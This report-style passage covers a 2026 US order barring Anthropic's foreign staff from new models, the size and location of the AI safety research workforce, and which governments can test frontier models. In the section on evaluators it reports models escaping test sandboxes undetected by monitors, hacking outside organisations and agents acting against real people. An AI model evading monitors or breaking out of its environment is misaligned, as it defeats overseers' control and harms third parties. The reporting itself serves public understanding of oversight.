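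Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to Mythos 5 for ten weekdays and to Fable 5 for twelve. They could still use Anthropic's older models, write code and advise colleagues, but they could not lawfully run the new filter on the model it was meant to protect. For the last four days, they could use Mythos 5 but needed a licence for Fable 5, even though Fable 5 was the same model with more safeguards.

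Some of the people who lost access were probably working on the problem that worried the government. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards against hacking. Albergotti reported that many of the company's employees are foreign nationals, so the enlarged group probably included some. Rozenshtein warned on 15 June that a control on the weights might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

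There is no sign that this delayed the repair by much. Security experts had told the Financial Times that fixing such a flaw would take weeks, and Anthropic had a new filter within 18 days. The new filter blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one. It is unknown whether the full team would have finished sooner or tuned the filter better.

The New York Times saw messages from employees' private chats and gives the best account of the mood inside Anthropic. NDTV's *US order on AI models leaves Anthropic workers confused* relays one worker's question: "Does anyone know what to believe?" Managers' explanations kept changing. Staff first heard that the problem was foreign companies' access to the models, and later that someone had found a serious flaw. A longer extract, *Anthropic Employees Accuse Trump Administration of Targeting Them* (2026), describes people in a "holding pattern"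 who worried about customers and the company's plan to go public. Some thought the government was targeting Anthropic, which was already in court with the Pentagon. None of the published messages mention moving abroad, but journalists must have chosen them from a great many.

### What other labs wanted for their foreign researchers

Other labs had been discussing their foreign staff with the government before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of frontier models before release, without the ban on foreign employees that officials had floated. A person close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that companies had spent the following days ensuring that foreign researchers could keep developing the most advanced models. The same person said the letter to Anthropic banned that practice.

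Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that weekend that the company had argued the point forcefully with the government. He reasoned that a lab can keep its lead only if it can recruit top researchers from every country. The Information made the message public in a report, which The State of AI summarises in *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026). Both accounts come from OpenAI's side, and neither includes the terms the companies asked for or how officials responded.

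The clearest concession was Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which changed the test for access from a person's nationality to their employer's reputation. A Chinese analyst at an approved American bank could use Mythos 5 without an individual licence, while an American professor whose university was not on the list still had no access. This suited employers because one approval covered all their staff, and it also gave the government a say in which employers were approved.

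That letter covered one model. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, but OpenAI said the request concerned which customers would get the model first. Google was also in talks with the government before releasing new coding models, according to a Reuters report that WDEZ carried. Just Security concludes that the settlement applied only to Anthropic's two models and that any lab could face a similar order over a future model.

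The labs have a strong argument against a permanent ban. Albergotti wrote on the night of the order that applying the same rule to every company might make it illegal to develop frontier models, because so many foreigners work on them. Officials who want American labs to stay ahead of Chinese ones have good reason to avoid that, which may be why Anthropic's foreign staff got Mythos 5 back before most of its customers regained access to either model.

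### Departures and foreign offers

No researcher is publicly known to have left Anthropic or the United States because of the order, although Gary Marcus predicted that it would send many Chinese-born researchers home. The New York Times report mentioned no resignations, but it appeared within a week of the order, when few people would have had time to find another job.

Foreign governments mostly tried to obtain the models or attract the company, rather than recruit its staff. At the G7 summit on 17 June, President Macron discussed how to make the most advanced models available through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Foreign government evaluators had lost access along with everyone else. Some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off a model a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to build up its own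 AI.

Austria went furthest. Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* reported on 28 June that Alexander Proell, the state secretary for digitalisation, had asked the European Commission to explore bringing Anthropic into the EU. He offered legal certainty, market access and capital, but did not say how the move would work.

The order itself would have blocked most of such a move. On the day of the Reuters report, sending Fable 5 to any country still required a licence. Anthropic could have rented offices and hired people in Vienna, but it would have needed Lutnick's permission to send them the weights.

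Two British invitations to Anthropic came before the June order, in response to the company's dispute with the Pentagon. In April, Britain was trying to persuade Anthropic to expand there, with ideas ranging from a larger London office to a second stock market listing, according to The Manila Times' *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defense clash, FT says* (2026). The mayor of London had also written to the company, as City AM reported in *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London*. As reported, none of these offers included a visa or a grant for individual researchers.

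The order could more plausibly hurt later recruitment than cause a wave of departures. Rozenshtein argues that a lasting control on weights would make it very hard for American labs to attract foreign talent. A machine learning graduate in Zurich, for example, might see American labs as riskier employers after the order.

### Why so short an order says little about migration

An engineer who decided on 13 June to leave would have needed a new job, a visa for another country and perhaps a school for her children, so she would probably have moved in the autumn, months after the order ended. Counts based on conference papers would take even longer to show her move, because researchers had submitted their papers for NeurIPS 2026 before Lutnick wrote.

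Investors had valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion, and weeks before the order it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Employees with shares had a strong financial reason to stay until the sale, even if the order angered them, so a low number of resignations wouldn't show that foreign staff didn't mind it.

Even a full list of departures might not show whether the order drove people out. If Anthropic had, say, 600 foreign employees and a tenth of them left in a normal year, about 60 departures would be expected, but chance alone could easily make that 45 or 75. The order would have to drive out at least 15 extra people before its effect could be distinguished from chance.

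Anthropic could use its own records to make a better comparison, between foreign staff on visas, who lost access to the models, and immigrant staff with green cards, who kept it. Both groups heard the same news and had the same prospects from the share sale. If departures rose more among visa holders in the year after the order, the order would be a likely cause, unless visa rules had changed in the meantime. The company has not published such figures.

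Moving abroad would not have restored access for the people the order shut out. A British engineer who lost Mythos 5 in San Francisco would have lost it in London too, because the licence requirement applied to foreign persons everywhere. A visa limit, by contrast, stops affecting someone who settles in another country. The engineer's best way to regain access to a frontier model was a job at OpenAI or Google, whose models the order did not cover, and that would have kept her in California.

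Verfassungsblog's *Banned From the Future* (2026) argues that citizenship, which governments have traditionally used to control who enters their territory, now also determines who may use vital technology. At Anthropic, the order restricted access by citizenship for employees who had already passed through the visa system and who kept their jobs and salaries throughout, so migration figures don't record its effect on them.

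If 30 of 100 people working on Fable 5's safeguards were foreign nationals, the order would have taken away 12 working days with the model from each of them. That is 360 working days in total, or about a year and a half of one person's time. Not all of that time would have been wasted, since they had other work to do. But a count of researchers by country would have shown no change between May and July.

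The order may affect staffing even after it ends. Managers at American labs now know that a letter can bar foreign staff from a model in 90 minutes, so they may choose an American or a green-card holder to lead the next model's safety tests over a better-qualified Canadian. No lab has said it does this. It would be fairer to let the Canadian lead and give each important test a second person whom a similar order wouldn't cover.

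## Where AI safety researchers work, and whether they have moved

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of the employees whom the June order shut out worked on safety, and outsiders know little more about the rest of the field. No published study seems to have tracked AI safety researchers from before a national security control to after it. Studies could track conference authors and Chinese-born scientists this way because those people publish many papers over the years, each listing an address. Safety researchers are harder to track because many work inside companies, publish irregularly and took up the subject only in the past few years. For now, the best anyone can do is estimate how many there are, where they work and how many come from abroad, then calculate the effects of different departure rates.

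### How many there are

An informal count in 2025 found about 600 people working full time on technical AI safety at 67 organisations, double the same compiler's estimate for 2022. The compiler estimated each organisation's headcount from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. A reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years and thought the latest figure might be 50 to 100 percent too low. The true number in 2025 was therefore probably between 600 and 1,200.

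In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated how many people work on safety at the leading labs. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, about 373 of the more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked on safety full time. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic may therefore employ between a third and three-fifths of the field. That range is loose because the lab and field counts come from different years and neither used a strict definition of safety work.

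The nature of safety work helps explain the concentration of researchers. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field's research directions, finds that questions of foundations and strategy made up 67 percent of notable events in 2005–2013 and 6 percent in 2024–2026. Technical work rose to about 60 percent and clustered around a few organisations, of which Anthropic was the best connected. Unlike philosophical writing about the dangers of AI, which can be done anywhere, running experiments on the strongest models requires an employer that has them.

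AI safety researchers are too small a group for general figures on AI workers to show what happens to them. *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*, from the American think tank EIG, lists estimates of the US AI workforce ranging from 40,300 to 285,235. Even if all 600 people in the 2025 count worked in the United States, they would make up about 1.5 percent of the lowest estimate.

### Safety papers by country

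Safety papers are spread much more widely across countries than full-time safety staff. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts English-language safety papers by the countries of their authors' employers, so a paper with authors employed in two countries counts for both. ETO's *AI safety* gives 2019 to 2024 totals for all these papers and for a smaller set with about five times as many citations each.

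| Country | Safety papers, 2019–2024 | Share of all | Growth over the period | Share of the highly cited set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 4% |

By the end of the period, the American lead was smaller than the six-year totals suggest. If output in both countries grew at a steady rate, American authors published about 2,500 safety papers in 2024 and Chinese authors about 2,100.

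ETO probably defines safety very broadly. The shares it reports imply about 56,000 papers worldwide. Bosch, a German company best known for car parts and appliances, is among the ten companies with the most papers, while OpenAI and Anthropic are not. Much of this work is presumably on topics such as reliable driver assistance, which a security official would not associate with frontier models.

A narrower count comes from researchers who used a language model to sort every paper that three leading machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. They classed 2,328 of the 55,794 as safety papers, and the share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. Google DeepMind staff wrote or co-wrote 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI staff 74 and Anthropic staff 51. Only about 600 of the 2,328 had a confirmed link to a specialised safety organisation or funder, including 150 of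 the 954 from 2026.

Most of the recent growth has therefore come from people outside the specialised organisations, mainly at universities. A doctoral student in Munich who writes two papers on making a model refuse dangerous requests adds to this count but not to the count of 600. Neither count would show whether she later left Germany.

### The Bay Area and London

Nobody seems to have counted safety researchers by city. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, so nearly everyone in Olson's estimate works for a company based in one of those two cities, though not necessarily at its headquarters. Among the independent groups, METR and Redwood Research are in Berkeley, across the bay from San Francisco, and Apollo Research is in London.

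The largest training programme, MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), operates in the same places. It pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that the programme had trained 446 fellows in four years, that about 80 percent of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and that about 10 percent had co-founded a safety start-up, including Apollo. *Apply to MATS 9.0*, an earlier announcement, reports more than 200 alumni at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, Redwood, METR and Apollo, but does not give a figure for each.

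Those figures come from a programme that is recruiting, but a separate review of more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships also found that roughly 80 percent had stayed in the field. That review relied on quick personal judgements about who counted as having stayed. A MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 is less useful because only 123 people answered, the organisers warn that successful graduates were more likely to reply, and the written summary gives lower shares of alumni at safety organisations than the table does.

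The MATS programme offers an extension, a longer stay for fellows with promising projects. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that about 45 percent of the 36 fellows in that extension worked from London, 11 percent from Berkeley and the rest remotely, whereas most fellows spend the main programme in Berkeley. American visas are one possible reason for the difference, but some fellows may have followed a mentor or preferred London.

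### How many are foreign, and what visas do to them

The foreign share of safety staff is unknown. The closest figure is from MATS, which describes roughly half its fellows as international. That figure covers trainees rather than employees, and MATS doesn't define "international". A British fellow in the London office may count as international even though no British control applies to her. Half is still a reasonable assumption. The safety field recruits many people from AI-related graduate programs at American universities, where the foreign share of full-time students is higher, at 70 percent.

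No survey seems to have asked safety researchers whether visas get in the way of their work. In the 2021 survey of AI researchers in general, 69 percent of those in the United States complained of visa problems, the highest share of any country, compared with 44 percent in Britain.

According to its *Frequently asked questions*, MATS arranges J-1 exchange visitor visas for foreigners coming to its programme in Berkeley. Applicants who have trouble getting one can probably work from the London office instead, but MATS does not help with British visas. An Indian engineer who couldn't get into the United States would have to arrange entry to Britain herself or ask her mentor to take her on remotely. MATS discourages remote work because fellows learn so much from seeing each other every day.

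London may play the role for safety trainees that Vancouver played for Microsoft. A fellow who works there stays in the field and may sit near people from Google DeepMind. MATS could work out from its own files how many fellows end up in London for this reason. Many more people are never admitted, since about 2,200 applied for roughly 120 places in the summer 2026 programme.

### China's safety researchers

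Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, has tracked Chinese safety research for several years. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024), it counted nearly 15 technical papers on frontier AI safety a month over the previous six months and named 11 research groups that wrote a large share of them. It counted about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

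That is almost four times as many papers in about two years, but it doesn't mean that safety researchers have been moving to China. Safety papers at the three big conferences doubled from 370 in 2024 to 744 in 2025, so Chinese output has grown roughly as fast as the whole field. Monthly counts also vary with conference deadlines.

Chinese safety researchers study subjects similar to those of Western groups. By 2024 they were working on ways to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, on misuse in biology and chemistry, and on tests for whether models seek power. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes more recent papers on safer models for designing proteins and on the risk that AI agents copy themselves.

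Chinese safety work is mostly in universities and state-backed institutes, while American safety staff are concentrated in companies. Tsinghua University has more papers in ETO's highly cited set than any other institution, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024) describes Shanghai AI Lab as a government-backed institution that mainly supports the Chinese AI industry but also runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for testing models. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, after the AI agent OpenClaw raised security worries, Tsinghua and the financial technology company Ant Group worked on a framework for protecting it, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute published an audit tool.

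Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* says that in July 2026 Concordia launched a new version of its platform for monitoring the risks of frontier models and reported that several had crossed a key threshold. EconoTimes notes that no figures show how much money reaches independent safety researchers in China, who may therefore depend on universities and the state.

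It is hard to tell how many of these researchers trained in China, because ETO and Concordia count papers and don't record where authors studied. The institutions are Chinese, and the 2024 report shows that a small number of groups do much of the work. At DeepSeek, just over half the authors whose careers could be traced had never left Chinese institutions. Safety groups may be similar, or their leaders may be more international, since professors at top Chinese universities often have foreign doctorates. Someone could settle much of this in a week by checking the CVs of the people who lead Concordia's 11 groups to see who returned from abroad, and when.

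### What a few departures would do

This estimate assumes that half of the 600 people in the 2025 count, or 300, are foreign nationals in the country where they work. The low scenario assumes that 2 percent of them leave that country each year, about the rate at which established Chinese AI researchers left American institutions between 2019 and 2025. The high scenario assumes 10 percent, which is deliberately pessimistic, but several pressures could raise the rate at once. Carnegie Endowment notes that Chinese companies and universities now offer work at the forefront of AI that was rare there five or ten years ago. It adds that daily flights between China and the United States were still below 30 percent of their pre-pandemic level in late 2025, which makes it harder for Chinese staff in America to see their families.

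| | 2 percent leave a year | 10 percent leave a year |
|---|---|---|
| People who leave in the first year | 6 | 30 |
| As a share of the whole field | 1% | 5% |
| People gone after five years, without replacements | 29 | 123 |
| Chance that a ten-person team with five foreign members loses at least one in a year | 10% | 41% |
| Chance that it loses two or more | 0.4% | 8% |

The first three rows depend on assumptions about the field's size and its share of foreign nationals. At the high rate, 18 people would leave in the first year if 30 percent of the field were foreign nationals, and 42 would leave if 70 percent were. If the field has 1,200 people, the number of departures would double, but the share of the field that leaves would stay the same.

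Neither rate of departure would shrink the field. Its full-time technical staff has grown by about 21 percent a year, or 126 people a year for a field of 600. Research fellowships were also expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. Even at the high rate, recruits would outnumber leavers by about four to one.

Departures would hurt individual teams more than the field as a whole. At the high rate, four in ten of these ten-person teams would lose at least one person each year. The calculation also treats each departure as a separate decision, although friends often leave together to start something new. In the low case, the six people who leave are only 1 percent of the field, but if they all came from one team, its project would probably end.

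The effect on safety work also depends on how senior the departing researchers are. Organisations in the field report that junior researchers are plentiful and that people who can supervise them are scarce. A team of ten that checks whether a model is hiding its abilities might have two senior members who design the tests and eight juniors who run them. If one of the senior members moved to Zurich, the team would lose 10 percent of its staff and half the people who design its tests. It could replace a junior from the next group of fellows, but replacing a senior member might take a year.

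These small numbers also help explain why nobody has measured the effect of a control on safety researchers. If a rule raised the expected number of departures from six a year to nine, it would take several years to distinguish the increase from chance variation, and by then the government might have changed the rule.

### Concentration and scattering

Whether it matters that researchers leave depends partly on whether the field is better off in a few places or in many. One argument for spreading them out is that a concentrated field is easy to disrupt. In June 2026, a letter to one company barred all its foreign staff from two models. Most of them would have been unaffected if they had worked in five organisations under three governments.

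People who leave a lab can also become independent critics. A researcher who depends on a lab for her salary, her shares and perhaps her visa has reasons to keep quiet about its mistakes. But many of these critics may then depend on the same donor. In the conference count, 120 safety papers credited Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), while the next most credited philanthropic funder had 10.

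The third reason to welcome some scattering is that experts disagree about which approach to AI safety will work. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd compares the programme to an index fund that backs many ideas at once. Researchers spread across several cities and employers are probably less likely to all pursue the same approach.

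Singapore is the clearest example of a newer centre. It has 3 percent of the highly cited papers in ETO's count (165, against Canada's 209), far more than expected for its population. The government hosted conferences in April 2025 and May 2026, and the second led to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). There is no evidence that displaced researchers built this community. Public money and good universities are the likelier explanation.

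The main argument against safety researchers scattering is that those who leave a lab lose access to its models. According to Kidd, most of the field's money and staff now go into building AI systems that can speed up safety research. Researchers who can use only the public version of a model, or an older one, will fall behind at this. They also can't warn anyone about a model they don't know exists. Thorbecke writes in a column that OpenAI and Anthropic face pressure from employees who reportedly worry that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely, and only insiders can apply that kind of pressure.

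Scattering researchers does little harm in the subjects where most papers appear, but a good deal in those that bear most directly on safety capacity. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the largest subject in the conference count, with 657 of the 2,328 papers, and a researcher can do much of it in Warsaw or Nanjing on a model whose weights are public. Tests for dangerous abilities and methods for monitoring a model's behaviour account for only 108 papers between them, but they have to be done on the newest models, and they are the work that a government or a worried public would most want.

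How people leave also matters. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, has said that Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. Apollo gave London another centre of expertise because he had first learned the work from people in the field and stayed in contact with them. A rule that makes an engineer leave in a hurry, perhaps for a country whose researchers her old colleagues are not allowed to share information with, is much less likely to lead to a new organisation like Apollo.

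The hardest case to judge is a Chinese safety researcher who leaves San Francisco for a lab in Shanghai. Her old team would have one fewer researcher, and she would no longer have access to its models. But Chinese labs also build frontier models and seem to have fewer people checking them, so she might prevent more harm there than as one of 200 safety staff at OpenAI. She would probably do the most good if she could still talk to her old colleagues, but travel rules on one side and export rules on the other make that difficult.

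## Which governments can examine a frontier model

A researcher who leaves a lab's safety team may join a government evaluator. The United States, Britain, the European Union and China all have evaluators, but their access to models and their legal powers differ widely.

### Britain

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) probably has the largest team of government testers. AISI lists more than 100 technical staff, and its leaders have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the government has given it £360 million, and staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year. Many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies.

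The testers attack a model much as a criminal would, then tell its developer what worked. In the spring, they needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. They have found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model they have tested.

AISI has no regulatory power, so it tests only what companies choose to give it, and it doesn't learn how they trained the models. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos, a model Anthropic was withholding from the public. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In September Anthropic declined to let AISI test a later version, Mythos 5.1, before release. The refusal worried British officials, according to the Financial Times, cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

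By December AISI had tested another unreleased Anthropic model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) drew on tests that included a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. In one test, models tried to escape from a weak simulated sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, while a monitoring program watched them. Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Even without its safeguards, the model refused to try in 64 percent of the runs. A tester with only the public version would probably have met more refusals and learned much less.

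AISI also tested a newer model under the code name DERWENT and did not disclose who built it. Companies may therefore be attaching conditions to access.

Skilled testers also need a secure environment for their tests. In August AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests, restricted the agents' internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It was not ready to resume most of the work until the end of September.

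### The United States

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has far less money. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, while CAISI will receive about $10 million this year, according to The Star. If each employee cost $250,000, $15 million would pay for 60 people and leave nothing for computers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to write CAISI into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

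Labs cooperate with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, as Anthropic did in June, but testing before release is voluntary and CAISI can't require access to any model. The department's power to compel labs belongs to the bureau that runs export controls, which is why the department could force Anthropic to withdraw two models in an evening.

Outsiders may also learn less from CAISI than they used to. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd wanted CAISI to resume publishing them.

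CAISI's website carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. Anyone can download the model's weights, so CAISI did not need permission to test it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, employs more than 140 people, but most of them don't test models. In June the Commission said the safety unit had just over 40 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A few weeks later, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. That unit and the regulation and compliance unit have 71 people in total, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

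The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how an examination works. The European Commission first issues a decision specifying the access it wants and the deadline. It can ask for the weights, the source code and anything else the company's employees can access. It can have the company turn off logging so that the company doesn't see which tests officials run, and it can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

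In urgent cases, the European Commission can keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The EU AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever its offices are (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission therefore has power over OpenAI because OpenAI has European customers, and it would have the same power if no safety researchers lived in Europe.

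The AI Office hasn't yet shown what it can do with these powers. Earlier in the year, it and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to Mythos, although Anthropic offered the model to the EU's cybersecurity agency. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "We learned of it from a corporate blog," said Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament. Anthropic reported that one of its models had got into three outside organisations during testing.

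OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission's spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only the requests and was assessing the replies.

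An investigation would test how far the AI Act reaches, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk, but some lawyers doubt it. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can examine a model on sale in Paris but might have no say over a more dangerous one a lab in San Francisco is still testing.

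### China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public to explain their training data and how their algorithms work during inspections. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, the assessments have concentrated on banned content, such as criticism of Communist Party rule. A company that develops a model but doesn't offer it to the public in China is exempt, which leaves Chinese officials with a gap similar to the European one.

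China's technical testers work at state-backed organisations such as Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing AI Safety Institute. China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes is a grouping of existing organisations, and there seems to be no public count of how many people test frontier models for it. Chinese testers have no known access to unreleased American models, and the Chinese government has no obvious legal authority over OpenAI or Anthropic, which don't offer their models in China.

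| | Staff and pay | Access to unreleased models | Legal power over the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | More than 100 technical staff, up to £145,000 a year | By agreement with each lab: refused for Mythos 5.1, given for Mythos 5.2 | None specific to testing |
| United States | Budget of $10–15 million a year | By agreement with each lab | Testers have none, but the Commerce Department can use export controls |
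| European Union | About 40 in the safety unit, new staff on one-year contracts | Limited before August; reach over models still in research is in dispute | Can demand access, order changes, bar a model from the market and impose fines |
| China | No public count | No known access to American models; unclear for Chinese ones | Assessment, registration and inspection of public services |

### Who may become an evaluator

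Security and citizenship rules also limit whom the evaluators can hire. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for the 2027 posts from specialists in testing models, monitoring them and protecting their weights. Applicants must be citizens of an EU country, know one EU language thoroughly and a second satisfactorily, and pass the EU's staff selection tests. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of no more than six.

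The EU AI Office can recruit from abroad, but only EU citizens can apply. That excludes a British tester at AISI and an Indian engineer who lost access to Mythos 5 in San Francisco in June. Early members of the office's safety unit came from Oxford, Google and AISI, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

Outsiders can also take part through the Scientific Panel, whose 60 independent experts advise the AI Office and can alert it to dangers across the EU. At least 80 percent must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Switzerland, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. That leaves at most 12 places for everyone else.

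American rules are also strict, because a 1976 executive order reserves most civil service jobs for American citizens and nationals. If half the people entering AI safety research are foreign, as the MATS figures suggest, CAISI has to do without many of them or bring them in as temporary guests. A Senate bill, described in congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would tighten these arrangements with research-security rules for outside fellows and ease them with a special authority to hire technical experts until 2035. Testing would remain voluntary under the bill.

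AISI is the most open of the three. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, is an American who went there after Harvard instead of taking a job in San Francisco. But the higher levels of British security vetting normally require several years' residence, so a researcher who has just moved from Bangalore may have to wait for the most sensitive work. She could start testing a chatbot for bad medical advice long before she could read the intelligence on who might misuse it.

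### Foreign evaluators and the June order

The licence requirement in the Commerce Department's June order covered foreign governments' testers, though the order didn't name foreign governments. It probably covered even Davies, an American working in London. The partial release of 26 June did not help AISI, which would have had to wait until the order ended on 30 June. AISI doesn't seem to have said publicly whether it was using either model when the order arrived or whether it asked for a licence.

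An 18-day interruption does little harm if the tests are already complete, but it would be serious in the week or two before a release, when a lab can still delay the launch. Anthropic refused AISI in September, less than three months after the order, but there is no public evidence that the order caused the refusal.

A similar order today could leave a company unable to obey both European and American law. Suppose the Commission demanded the weights of an Anthropic model while the Commerce Department required a licence to export them. European law would require Anthropic to hand them over by a deadline, and American law would forbid it to do so without the licence. Flying the European officials to California wouldn't help, because the deemed export rule would apply there.

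The US government might well side against the EU. According to NIST, which houses CAISI, the center's duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

### Evaluators inside the labs

In the autumn, American labs gave private testers better access than most governments have. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, had received access much like an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators get less access.

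OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works on an agreed subject and publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

The arrangement solves a problem that AISI has, since testers who work inside a lab can see how a model develops instead of first getting access shortly before release. Unlike bank examiners, though, METR's testers need the consent of the company they examine, Anthropic. Export controls could also interrupt their access, because any foreign member of METR's team would have lost access to Mythos 5 in June, as Anthropic's own foreign staff did.

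The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It has one Republican backer, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The bill would also make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to other people. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The rival MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. All three bills would let the government block dangerous models and would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

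None of the three is law. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, the United States could examine models earlier and more closely than any other government, but it would need far more testers than $15 million a year can pay for. The usual citizenship rule would probably apply to those testers, so the government might have to compete with the labs for the minority of safety researchers who are American.

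### Does oversight follow researchers?

Some people expect a country that attracts safety researchers to gain influence over AI, and there is some evidence for this. AISI got access to Mythos in April when the AI Office could not. AISI had more than twice as many testers and a record of finding faults that companies then fixed. Labs have a practical reason to share models with people who can improve them.

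But AISI still had about 100 staff both when Anthropic turned it away in September and when it was testing Mythos 5.2 for its December study, so its skills can't explain both decisions. The AI Office's safety unit gained the power to fine labs and order them to open their models on 2 August, although nobody new had joined since the day before. These changes were independent of staffing because Anthropic controlled AISI's access and European legislators had set the date on which the AI Office gained its powers.

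Google DeepMind is perhaps the clearest example, because its headquarters are in London but AISI has no legal right to inspect its models. Parliament could pass a law granting that right. Having DeepMind's researchers in the UK would make such a law easier to carry out, but doesn't itself give AISI that right.

The claim is stronger for models whose weights are public, such as GLM-5.2, because testing them takes only skill and computing power. But if a tester in Warsaw found that an open Chinese model gave good advice on making a nerve agent, she could warn the company and the public, but neither she nor any government could recall the copies already downloaded.

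### Fifty researchers in London or Brussels

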